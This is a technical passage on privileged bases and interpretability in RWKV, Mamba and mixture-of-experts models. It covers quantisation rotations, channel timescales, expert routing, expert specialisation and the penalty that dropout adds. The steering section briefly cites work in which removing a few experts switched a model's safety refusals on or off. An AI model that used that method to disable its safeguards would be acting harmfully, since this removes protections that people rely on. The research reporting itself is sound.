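| Hyena | None | Short filters, gate, long filter, gate |
| Mamba | None | Short filter, SiLU, recurrence, gate |
| RWKV-4 time mixing | Token shift | Decaying average, gate |
| RWKV-4 channel mixing | Token shift; gate after the last matrix | Squared ReLU |

In Mamba, dense matrices separate the residual stream from the per-channel operations inside each block. The stream can therefore be rotated freely, like a transformer's, once the RMSNorm gains are folded into the matrices that follow them. The block's inner channels can only be reordered, because a SiLU follows the short filter. In RWKV-4, some per-channel operations act on the stream before the matrices mix its channels.

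### Token shift in RWKV-4

Token shift is a depthwise convolution over two tokens whose weights add up to 1. Let M be the diagonal matrix of the weights on the current token, and W the dense matrix that follows. The block computes

rₜ = W(Mxₜ + (I − M)xₜ₋₁)

Multiplying out gives the matrix WM for the current token and W(I − M) for the previous token. If the network stored these as two unrelated matrices U and V, it could compensate for any rotation R of the stream by changing them to UR⁻¹ and VR⁻¹, so token shift would not constrain the basis.

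RWKV-4 stores W and M instead, so the two matrices can't change independently. The new versions W′ and M′ must satisfy

W′M′ = WMR⁻¹ and W′(I − M′) = W(I − M)R⁻¹

Adding the equations gives W′ = WR⁻¹. Putting this into the first one gives WR⁻¹M′ = WMR⁻¹. If W maps different inputs to different outputs, as a typical trained matrix of this shape does, it follows that

M′ = RMR⁻¹

M′ must be diagonal, which is the same condition that applies to a learned gain with no matrix to absorb it. When the shift weights all differ, only signed permutations satisfy this condition.

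For example, let W be the identity and M = diag(1, 0), so that the block reads the first channel from the current token and the second from the previous one. After a rotation by 45 degrees, M′ would have to be

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

The off-diagonal entries combine the two channels, which a list of shift weights can't do. For D model channels, the tied form has D² + D parameters, while two free matrices would have 2D². The tied form lacks the extra parameters needed to accommodate a rotation.

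Equal shift weights between channels are unlikely to restore much freedom to change basis. Two channels can mix only if their weights agree in every list of shift weights, and the smallest released RWKV-4 model has 60 lists, five in each of its 12 layers.

By contrast, the gain G of the LayerNorm before the token shift can still be folded into W. Diagonal matrices commute, so WMG = (WG)M. A per-coordinate operation can therefore commute with a diagonal matrix even when it does not commute with a rotation.

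The gate at the end of the channel-mixing block places a second restriction on changes of basis in the stream. It multiplies each model channel by a factor that depends on the input, and, as in a squeeze-and-excitation block, no matrix separates it from the stream. This gate would rule out rotations even if the shift weights were all equal. It also prevents LayerNorm's mean subtraction from being folded into the preceding matrix, which rules out flipping the signs of only some channels. RWKV-4's stream therefore allows fewer changes of basis than that of a transformer with unfolded RMSNorm gains.

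RWKV-5 kept token shift as the same learned blend, which *Eagle and Finch* (2024) compares to a convolution of size 2. This blend lets a single layer form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. RWKV-6 made the blend depend on the input, so even two unrelated matrices can't absorb it, since they are the same for every input. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that this change lowered the loss per training step, but not by enough to justify the slowdown, so RWKV-7 returned to the fixed blend. RWKV-7 still uses a separate decay for each channel because this reduces the loss significantly, although it is harder to compute than the single number Mamba-2 uses per head.

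### What quantisation methods can rotate

Engineers who compress these models run into the same limits. They look for changes of basis that even out the channels, as QuaRot does. Jokar (2026) points out in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that such a change adds no computation at run time only if fixed neighbouring weights can absorb it.

In *LightMamba*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) quantised Mamba-2 to 4 bits. They folded the gain of the first RMSNorm and rotated the model channels, as QuaRot does in transformers. They also rotated the inner channels just before the output matrix, but this rotation has to be computed while the model runs. Mamba-2 has a second RMSNorm at that point. Folding its gain into the output matrix also leaves the function unchanged, but they kept the gain separate because folding it increased the rounding error.

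They then state that the recurrence itself can't be rotated, because multiplying the state by decays coordinate by coordinate doesn't commute with a rotation. That argument fits Mamba-1, but Mamba-2 has one decay per head. Let S be a head's state, with a row for each channel and a column for each state coordinate:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + xₜbₜᵀ

Here bₜ is the writing vector, including the step size. The equations in *LightMamba* don't label the axis that the rotation mixes. The single decay leaves the state coordinates free to rotate, and the same is true of the channels:

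RSₜ = αₜ(RSₜ₋₁) + (Rxₜ)bₜᵀ

This has the original form, so Mamba-2's recurrence allows rotations along either axis within a head. Only a rotation that mixes heads with different decays fails for the reason Wei and colleagues give.

In practice, the rotation still requires extra computation because of the operations around the recurrence. The vectors x and b come out of a short convolution and a SiLU, so the input matrix can't supply rotated versions of them. The model would have to rotate x after the SiLU and undo the rotation before the gate, at every token.

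Rescaling the inner channels meets a similar obstacle. *MambaQuant* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) divides each channel by its own factor s before the output matrix and multiplies the matching weights by s. In a transformer, neighbouring layers can often absorb such factors, but here SiLU and the recurrence prevent this. *MambaQuant* therefore adds s as a parameter to the gate's activation function, replacing SiLU(x) = x·σ(x) with x·σ(sx). When the gate's input weights are divided by s, this function receives x/s and returns (x/s)·σ(x), which is exactly SiLU(x)/s.

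*Quamba2* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quantises both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Channels leave the recurrence in the order in which they enter it, so the method can sort the channels and heads by size in advance, reorder the weights to match, and let channels of similar size share a scale.

### Outliers that stay and outliers that move

*Quamba2* relies on the large channels staying large from one input to the next. But Wei and colleagues report that in Mamba-2, extreme values appear in different channels for different tokens and can appear in any channel. Rescaling each channel by a fixed factor can't help much if the outliers keep moving. They found that this method lowered the quantisation error only from 19.5 to 18.8, while rotation lowered it to 13.1.

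*Quamba2* and *LightMamba* measured different points in the block. *Quamba2* found the stable channels in the input to the recurrence. *LightMamba* found the scattered outliers in the input to the output matrix of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, after the recurrence, the gate and the second RMSNorm. A gate that depends on the token can move outliers between channels. If two channels hold 10 and 2, gates of 0.1 and 1 turn them into 1 and 2, while gates of 1 and 0.1 turn them into 10 and 0.2. Both reports can therefore be correct, although neither tested whether the gate causes the difference.

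In *Q-Mamba*, Chen, Chen and colleagues found outliers along both axes of Mamba's memory, the state coordinates and the channels, and gave each axis its own set of scales.

*MambaQuant* offers less direct evidence on whether the variation in these models lines up with the stored channels. Xu and colleagues first tried rotating the channels with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size. The channels' variances remained uneven, and the rotation method that had worked for transformers reduced a small vision Mamba's accuracy by 21% even at 8 bits. Although they don't draw this conclusion, their formula for the variance of a rotated channel implies that if the stored channels were uncorrelated, a Hadamard rotation would give every new channel the average of the old variances. The remaining unevenness must come from correlations between the stored channels, so the directions of greatest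 variation don't all lie along stored axes.

For example, suppose two channels each have a variance of 5 but tend to rise and fall together, so that the variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). A 45-degree rotation makes these directions the new axes, so the channel variances become 9 and 1. To even out the variances, Xu and colleagues first rotated the directions of greatest variation onto the axes and then applied the Hadamard matrix, which gives 5 and 5 again. With this method and the modified SiLU, 8-bit models lost less than 1% in accuracy.

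### Channels as timescales

To see what a Mamba-1 channel does with the text, Ali and colleagues unrolled its recurrence. The output at token i is a weighted sum of the channel's inputs at earlier tokens j, with weights

αᵢⱼ = Σₙ Cᵢ[n]·(product of coordinate n's decays from j + 1 to i)·Δⱼ·Bⱼ[n]

These weights form a map of which tokens influence which, like an attention map in a transformer. A transformer layer has one map per head, while a Mamba layer has one per channel, computed by summing over the channel's state coordinates. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has three heads.

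All channels share B and C, so their maps differ only through their decay rates and step sizes. If two channels have one state coordinate each, and the first keeps 99% of it at every token and the second keeps 50%, an input from ten tokens ago retains 90% of its weight in the first channel and 0.1% in the second. Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over all channels to explain the predictions of whole models, so their explanations don't depend on what any single channel does.

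In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) plotted separate maps for five evenly spaced channels in one layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1. Three channels, which they call local, gave noticeable weight only to nearby tokens. The other two, which they call global, reached across the whole 2,000-token training length. On a text of 16,000 tokens, the global channels still reached only about as far as in training, because the decay keeps compounding.

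Their remedy makes only the global channels skip tokens whose step size is below a threshold, so the channel's state does not decay or otherwise change at those tokens. On a set of long-text tasks, this raised the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-1 from 8.37% to 17.33%, compared with 13.38% for an earlier method that drops tokens from all channels. This is causal evidence that the channels' timescales limit what the model can use, although the two methods differ in more than their choice of channels.

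Ye and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that there are two kinds of channel. They call a channel global if the fraction of its state that survives the training length, averaged over its state coordinates, is above a cutoff. They chose the cutoff that gave the best scores on the same set of tasks, which was 0.05 for a Mamba-2 model and 10⁻³⁰ for the Mamba-1 model. At a steady rate, a state that shrinks to 0.05 of its size over 2,000 tokens halves about every 460 tokens, and one that shrinks to 10⁻³⁰ halves about every 20. Many of the global channels in Mamba-1 may therefore have short memories. The average also hides differences within a channel, since one slow coordinate among 16 can put the whole channel in the global group. In Mamba-2, the average score stayed between 14.87% and 17.34% for every cutoff they tried from 0.00001 to 0.075. A continuous range of timescales would fit these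 results as well as two separate groups would.

### What else a channel can carry

Two channels with the same decays can still respond to different words, because each channel's input is its own weighted sum of the residual stream. This sum passes through a short filter and a SiLU, much as an MLP neuron's input passes through an activation function. In Mamba-1, each channel also has its own step size, which determines how strongly it writes at each token.

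In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected units in one layer of a Mamba with 130 million parameters, multiplied them by 5 or 2, and repeated the procedure on other models. Scores on six benchmarks rose by 8.27% on average. But their units come from weighted sums of hidden states over many tokens, and 668 of the 768 passed the selection. They also doubled units whose removal changed accuracy by less than 2% in either direction. Scaling up most of a layer can show that its overall strength matters, but it gives little evidence that particular channels have specialised functions.

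Mamba's step sizes tend to be large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a sequence. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) call this the state sink, by analogy with the attention sink. They labelled a channel a specialist if its step size rose sharply at the opening marker but not at the other token types they checked. In Mamba-1, between 19% and 29% of channels were specialists, and the share was higher in larger models.

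They then silenced the specialists and measured the loss on the first eight tokens of each text. In the 130-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 3.76 nats more than when they silenced the same number of other channels. A rise of that size makes the correct token about 43 times less likely. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.13 nats.

It is less certain that the specialist channels matter because of their step sizes. Setting the step size to zero had nearly as large an effect as silencing the channels, but the two interventions are almost the same, because a Mamba-1 channel with a step size of zero never writes to its state. When Jiang and Zhang instead held the step size at its median, the loss on the opening tokens rose by only 0.30 nats in the smaller model and 0.39 in the larger one, compared with 3.97 and 1.87 for silencing. Most of the specialists' effect therefore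 seems to depend on something other than the step-size signal that identified them.

In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share a step size, so Jiang and Zhang labelled whole heads. Silencing the specialist heads again did more damage than silencing random ones. But in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, silencing a second set of heads, chosen for their high activation, did at least as much damage on the opening tokens, although the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. A label can therefore predict damage without identifying every unit responsible for a function.

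Mamba-1 showed a similar result on another task, finding a fact hidden in a passage of 1,024 tokens. The intact 2.8-billion-parameter model succeeded in all 30 trials. It failed every trial when Jiang and Zhang silenced its specialist channels, and also when they silenced the same number of non-specialist channels that had large step-size activations.

Another check helps assess whether single channels are the right unit. Jiang and Zhang sorted the channels of each Mamba-1 layer into random groups of up to 64 and applied the same test to each group's average. About 29% to 30% of the groups qualified, almost the same share as for single channels. If specialists were scattered among unrelated channels, averaging over 64 of them would have hidden most of the specialisation. In some layers, nearly all channels probably respond to the opening marker together. In the most specialised layer of the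 2.8-billion-parameter model, 93% of the channels did.

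## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts layers

A gate can control a whole sub-network instead of a single coordinate. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer, several parallel MLPs, called experts, replace the usual MLP in a block, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router compares individual expert scores, much as a ReLU checks individual coordinates. It can therefore privilege the list of experts without privileging any axes of the residual stream.

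### Choosing two experts out of four

The router is a matrix P with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's normalised vector x to give one score per expert, s = Px. The layer keeps the k highest scores, and a softmax turns them into positive weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the k selected experts. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe a layer of this kind in *Mixtral of Experts*, with eight experts and k = 2. Their language model, Mixtral, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Some other models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting, so the weights of the selected experts add up to less than 1.

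With four experts, k = 2 and the input x = (1, 2), an invented router gives:

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.54) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | Not computed | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | Not computed | (0, 0) |

The layer outputs (0.73, 0.54).

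### Rotating the stream and blending the experts

Routing doesn't privilege the coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose a matrix R rotates the stream. Replacing P with PR⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged, because (PR⁻¹)(Rx) = Px. Each expert can absorb the rotation as an ordinary MLP does, so it outputs REᵢ(x). The weights gᵢ are single numbers, so the layer's output becomes Ry. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns x into (−0.71, 2.12) and the first router row into (1.41, 1.41), and the score is still 2 up to rounding. If the normalisation before the layer has a separate gain for each coordinate, the gains must be folded into both the router and the experts before the rotation.

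The list of scores has special axes, one per expert. Reordering the experts along with their router rows leaves the function unchanged, as *Guided by the Experts* (2025) notes for a model that uses all its experts at once. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because it affects neither the selection of experts nor the softmax, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out.

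Blending two experts generally fails. Suppose we replace E₁ and E₂ with

F₁ = (E₁ + E₂)/√2 and F₂ = (E₁ − E₂)/√2

Recovering E₁ then takes both blends, since E₁ = (F₁ + F₂)/√2. A token that used experts 1 and 3 would now need three experts, but k = 2 allows only two. F₁ would also need about twice as many hidden neurons as E₁, because it has to compute both original experts.

The experts are less sharply determined when they resemble each other. If two experts are identical, shifting weight between them when both are active doesn't change the layer's output. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes a milder version, in which changes to similar experts and their weights partly cancel on inputs that activate both.

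### A region of input space with its own network

A neuron in an ordinary MLP produces one number, which scales one fixed direction set by the output matrix. An expert consists of a region of input space and a network applied to inputs in that region, and its output can point in many directions.

If k = 1, expert i receives x when (pᵢ − pⱼ)·x > 0 for every other expert j, where pᵢ is row i of the router. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) show in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that the set of inputs routed to expert i is a convex cone, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points and every positive multiple of each point. With a larger k, the set is a union of such cones and need not be convex.

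Each layer of Mixtral has eight experts with 14,336 hidden neurons each, or 114,688 neurons per layer. These neurons are the coordinates of a gated MLP, so they form a privileged basis within each expert. Moving a neuron to another expert would generally change the layer's output, because the router activates the two experts on different tokens. An expert's neurons could thus be unreadable even if it handles only legal text, or readable even if it handles many unrelated kinds of text.

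Some models add shared experts, which process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed ones. If the layer simply adds the outputs of both shared experts, they form one wide MLP, and moving neurons between them doesn't change the function. The boundary between shared experts is then arbitrary, unlike the boundary between routed ones.

### Words, syntax and neighbouring tokens

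Jiang and colleagues recorded which experts Mixtral used on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. They found no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers. Mixtral used the experts in similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and the proportions differed slightly only for a synthetic collection of mathematics problems.

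The form of the text mattered more. The word "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and indentation in code always did, especially in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues also found that two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert in 23.6% to 28.4% of cases in the middle layer, depending on the type of text. Random assignment would give 12.5%, and the first layer was close to that, at 13.6% to 14.9%. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context and may therefore have similar vectors, which could explain the pattern without experts that track position.

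*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar result for another model. Most experts showed little preference for a domain, but some specialised in particular natural languages, and many tokens each went to the same few experts regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that context affected routing more in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The word "apple" in everyday text and in code activated mostly the same experts in the first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's context-independent routing came from insufficient training.

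Experts in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, specialise more strongly in vocabulary than Mixtral's do. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that in layer 7, one expert favours geographic terms, two favour connectors such as "Then" and "Therefore", and another favours family terms. The family expert is also among the three most active experts in that layer on books, where family terms are common. An expert can therefore seem to specialise in a subject because it specialises in that subject's words. Mixtral's weaker specialisation may result from how it was trained. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that its developers started from copies of an already trained MLP, a method called upcycling.

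### Do experts specialise in subjects?

Experts can specialise in subjects if developers first train them separately on those subjects. In *Self-MoE* (2024), the router sent coding tasks mainly to the coding expert and knowledge tasks mainly to the knowledge expert. Routing matched subjects less closely in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), where the router sent one set of mathematics problems mostly to the code expert and a general expert, but relied more on the mathematics expert for another set.

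The evidence is more mixed for experts that develop during ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark into nine domains and compared which experts OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite used for each. The overlap between two domains' top experts, measured as the number in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would give about 0.07. In the layers described in detail, groups of two to five experts received 30% to 71% of the routing weight, even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts.

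They call such a group a "standing committee". Its members responded to question words, question marks and common words such as "the" across several domains, while technical terms rarely had a fixed expert. However, they measured routing only at the last token of each question. Some of the overlap may arise because multiple-choice prompts often end alike. A few experts could also dominate at that position even if the model used all its experts evenly over a whole text.

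Do, Le and Tran (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reporting domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible if most routing weight goes to general experts and a smaller share to experts that favour certain domains. Many of the tokens routed to an expert that favours one domain may also come from other domains.

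### How load balancing spreads a subject over many experts

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others undertrained. A common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

αN Σ fₑPₑ

Here N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens sent to expert e, Pₑ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and k = 1, even use gives a sum of 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1, while sending every token to one expert with probability 1 gives 4.

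The load-balancing penalty can work against specialisation by subject. If a batch contains only medical text, the router can reduce the penalty only by spreading medical tokens over all the experts. Computing the penalty over a larger and more varied batch lets medical tokens concentrate in some experts while other text fills the rest. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing over the whole training batch produced more interpretable specialisation than balancing over the small pieces that each device processes.

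Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain the penalty's effect by writing each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ is specific to the token. In a simplified model, minimising the penalty makes Pμ nearly the same for every expert. μ then adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score, so it has almost no effect on which experts are chosen.

They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b. In its deeper layers, the tokens' vectors grew more alike but the router's choices did not, because the router largely ignored the vectors' shared direction. The router in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty, did not suppress the shared direction. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser, and its vectors didn't grow more alike with depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

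### Similar vectors go to similar experts

A router must treat similar vectors similarly, whatever they represent. For any two tokens,

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch a vector. Two tokens with nearly equal vectors therefore get nearly equal scores and, unless some scores are almost tied, the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a sharper bound that gives most weight to the directions in which the data vary most, and observed the expected pattern in five models.

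Tokens with very different vectors can go to the same expert. Mixtral's router, for example, maps 4,096 coordinates to eight scores, so at least 4,088 independent directions in its input have no effect on the routing.

These properties mean that an expert's coherence can come from the representation alone. The experts may still be meaningful, because nearby vectors may represent related things, but even a router with random weights would tend to group similar tokens. A good control would therefore replace the trained router rows with random ones, adjust them so that each expert receives the same number of tokens as before, and compare how coherent the groups are. Comparing an expert's tokens with a random sample of tokens is a much weaker test.

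The geometry also doesn't have to follow human categories. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured which experts three MoE models used on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60% of their most-used experts, as did solutions to different problems by the same author. Solutions to the same problem by the same author overlapped much more. The author's way of writing thus affected routing about as much as the problem did. All the texts were mathematics, so this doesn't show that routing ignores broad subjects.

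Experts can also have similar representations even when they receive different inputs. *Beyond Routing* (2026) found that experts in image models responded most strongly to different images, but the distances between representations of a common set of images were very similar across experts.

### Can one description fit an expert?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks. They looked for passages where an expert added the largest vector to the residual stream, measured by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, and asked a language model to describe the expert in one sentence. One OLMoE expert completed chemical and biological word endings, another closed brackets in LaTeX, and a third worked mostly on patents and other legal text. An expert in ERNIE, another model, handled conjunctions.

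A second language model then used each description to predict which of twenty passages highly activated the expert. Ten of them did, and the other ten highly activated other experts. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where perfect predictions score 1 and answering "yes" for every passage scores 0.67. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real cases found.

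Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested the method under harder conditions in *RouterInterp*. Only 15% of their passages contained a token routed to the expert, and these were not chosen for strong activation. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best predict when the router selects an expert, then describes those features together. The table gives the average F1 scores.

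| Basis for predicting the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description of its strongest outputs, after Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description of 45 predictive features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the descriptions based on strong outputs were too narrow and scored zero. Descriptions of neurons based on their strongest activations have the same weakness.

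The predictive features were also diverse. Lasy and colleagues took 20 features for each expert and sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. The number should be close to 1 if each expert handled one coherent domain, and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. The benchmark of 1 is demanding, because a broad subject such as medicine might cover several clusters. But some experts combined features that don't fit any ordinary subject. One, for example, responded both to preprocessor commands in C and to spices and herbs.

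Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and suggest two reasons for it. Load balancing can split a subject among experts, as described above. Unrelated topics rarely appear together, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little interference, much as features do in superposition. Neither reason has been tested by changing the training, and the features explain only part of the routing. The longer descriptions may also account for some of the method's advantage.

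Herbst and colleagues used another measure to argue that experts perform narrow tasks. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. But their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, never decreases when clusters are subdivided. For example, an expert may promote medical words as much as the layer average, but only one of two equally common kinds. This difference appears only when the two kinds are in separate clusters. Higher values for finer clusters are therefore expected, and don't by themselves show that narrow tasks describe experts better than broad subjects.

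### Superposition and the neurons inside experts

Routing could also make the neurons inside experts easier to interpret. In an ordinary MLP, any feature can interfere with any other, but features stored in different experts can interfere only when both experts are active.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. They kept the total number of dimensions fixed and split the model into 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, so they had less superposition. The model without experts reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

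They describe models with less superposition as more "monosemantic", but they don't mean that features line up with neurons. Their toy experts couldn't show such alignment, because each expert compresses its input with a matrix W and reconstructs it with Wᵀ, with no activation function in between. Rotating the hidden vector by R changes W to RW, and (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so the function stays the same.

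Some superposition remained after models were split into experts. In 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, 387 had one and 152 had two or more. When an expert had one such feature and an input activated only that feature, the router chose that expert 67% of the time, compared with about 10% over all inputs.

Herbst and colleagues studied neurons in 12 language models, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained classifiers on between 1 and 64 neurons. In MoE models, single neurons often did nearly as well as larger sets, while in ordinary models they did clearly worse. The difference from ordinary models was larger for MoE models that activate a smaller share of their experts. For example, it was larger for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128, than for Mixtral, which activates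 2 of 8. OLMoE also beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer, so they searched far more groups of neurons in OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, than in a model with one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. The router may have removed most of the confusing cases, leaving fewer for a neuron to separate. A fairer comparison would classify the same tokens in both models and search equally many groups of neurons in each. Repeating the test after rotating the hidden activations would show whether the concepts align better with the stored axes than with rotated ones.

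Some designs try to make these units interpretable from the start. MONET greatly increases the number of experts so that each can cover less. Chaudhari and colleagues describe its purpose as editing a model's capabilities by switching experts on or off, and Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which instead targets the neurons inside the experts. MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU activations and a router that favours experts with sparse activations, because these are easier to interpret. Lasy and colleagues object that this approach needs more experts than is efficient or than high-performing open models typically have.

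### Removing and steering experts

Removing an expert is harder to interpret than setting a neuron to zero, because the router can select another expert in its place. If we remove expert 2 from the four-expert example, expert 3 replaces it, and the weight of expert 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.82. The change in the output then depends on expert 3's contribution and the new weights as well as on expert 2's lost contribution.

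Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts by writing sentences in which the description predicted that the expert would promote a certain word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word, and on sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. But OLMoE activates only eight of its 64 experts, so being in the top eight mostly means being selected, and a randomly chosen expert would be left out 87.5% of the time. The results show that the descriptions help predict routing, but the test removed no experts, so it does not show that the model needs them to produce the words.

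Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the standing committee of experts in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, this lowered MMLU accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to at least 36%, so much of the damage was a general failure to respond. They did not systematically mask random experts for comparison. Because the committee receives most of the routing weight in many layers, removing it might do similar damage whatever its members compute.

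Removing many experts can also do little harm. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when they included the model's answers. So an expert that seems unnecessary for processing a prompt can still matter for generating the answer.

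Some experts may matter because their outputs are large. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts that produce extreme activations and compares pruning them with pruning random experts. The random baseline makes this a better-controlled test than removing a committee alone, but damage from losing an extreme activation would not show that the expert stores a readable concept.

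Steering experiments give some evidence that groups of experts affect particular behaviours. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which removing a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. Do and colleagues steered models through domain-specific experts without further training and report better results than fine-tuning. Their method also performed well outside the target domains, so the results don't show that the selected experts serve only one subject.

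## Dropout, redundancy and reliance on single units

Dropout trains a network to work without some of its units. At each training step, it sets each coordinate of a layer to zero independently with a fixed probability, and scales up the rest so that the layer's average output stays the same. At a dropout rate of 1/2, it doubles the remaining coordinates. After training, all units stay active. Dropout therefore doesn't limit the changes of basis possible in the finished network, but it can influence which basis the network learns.

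### Random masks and Gaussian noise

Suppose a layer of two units represents a feature by the vector (1, 0), and the dropout rate is 1/2. The vector becomes (2, 0) half the time and (0, 0) the other half. If the layer instead represents the feature by the rotated vector (0.71, 0.71), the result is (1.41, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) or (0, 0), each with probability 1/4. The feature then disappears completely only a quarter of the time, so dropout affects the two directions differently.

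Randomness alone doesn't favour any axes. Isotropic Gaussian noise, for example, adds an independent Gaussian number of the same variance to every coordinate. Its distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating the layer and the neighbouring weights leaves the training problem unchanged.

A change of basis A leaves training with dropout unchanged only if it turns every mask B into a mask, ABA⁻¹. Some masks keep only one unit and so project every vector onto that unit's axis. So A must map each axis to an axis, which means it can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

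### The penalty that dropout adds

In a linear network with one hidden layer, we can calculate what dropout adds to the training loss. Let vᵢ be the incoming weights of hidden unit i and uᵢ its outgoing weights. For an input x, the network outputs

ŷ = Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·x)

Dropout multiplies each unit by a random factor rᵢ, which is 1/θ with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The mean of rᵢ is 1, and its variance is

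λ = θ(1/θ)² − 1 = (1 − θ)/θ

This is 1 for a dropout rate of 1/2 and about 0.11 for a rate of 0.1. If y is the target, the error with dropout is

(y − ŷ) − Σ (rᵢ − 1)uᵢ(vᵢ·x)

Now square this and average over the masks. All the cross terms vanish, because the factors are independent and each rᵢ − 1 has a mean of zero. The result is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²(vᵢ·x)²

If the input coordinates are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the average of (vᵢ·x)² is ‖vᵢ‖². Dropout therefore adds the penalty

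λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

For each hidden unit, the penalty multiplies the squared length of the incoming weights by the squared length of the outgoing weights. Rotating the hidden layer can change this penalty but leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

Suppose the network has two hidden units and must compute (3x₁, x₂), so its target matrix is diag(3, 1). The table compares two networks that compute this exactly. In both, each unit's incoming weights equal its outgoing weights.

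| Hidden units | Weights of the two units | Squared lengths | Penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature | (1.73, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1.22, 0.71) and (−1.22, 0.71) | 2 and 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Dropout favours the second network, in which both units respond to both inputs. It privileges the stored axes but places the features between them rather than along them. An L1 penalty on the activations, by contrast, favours having few active units.

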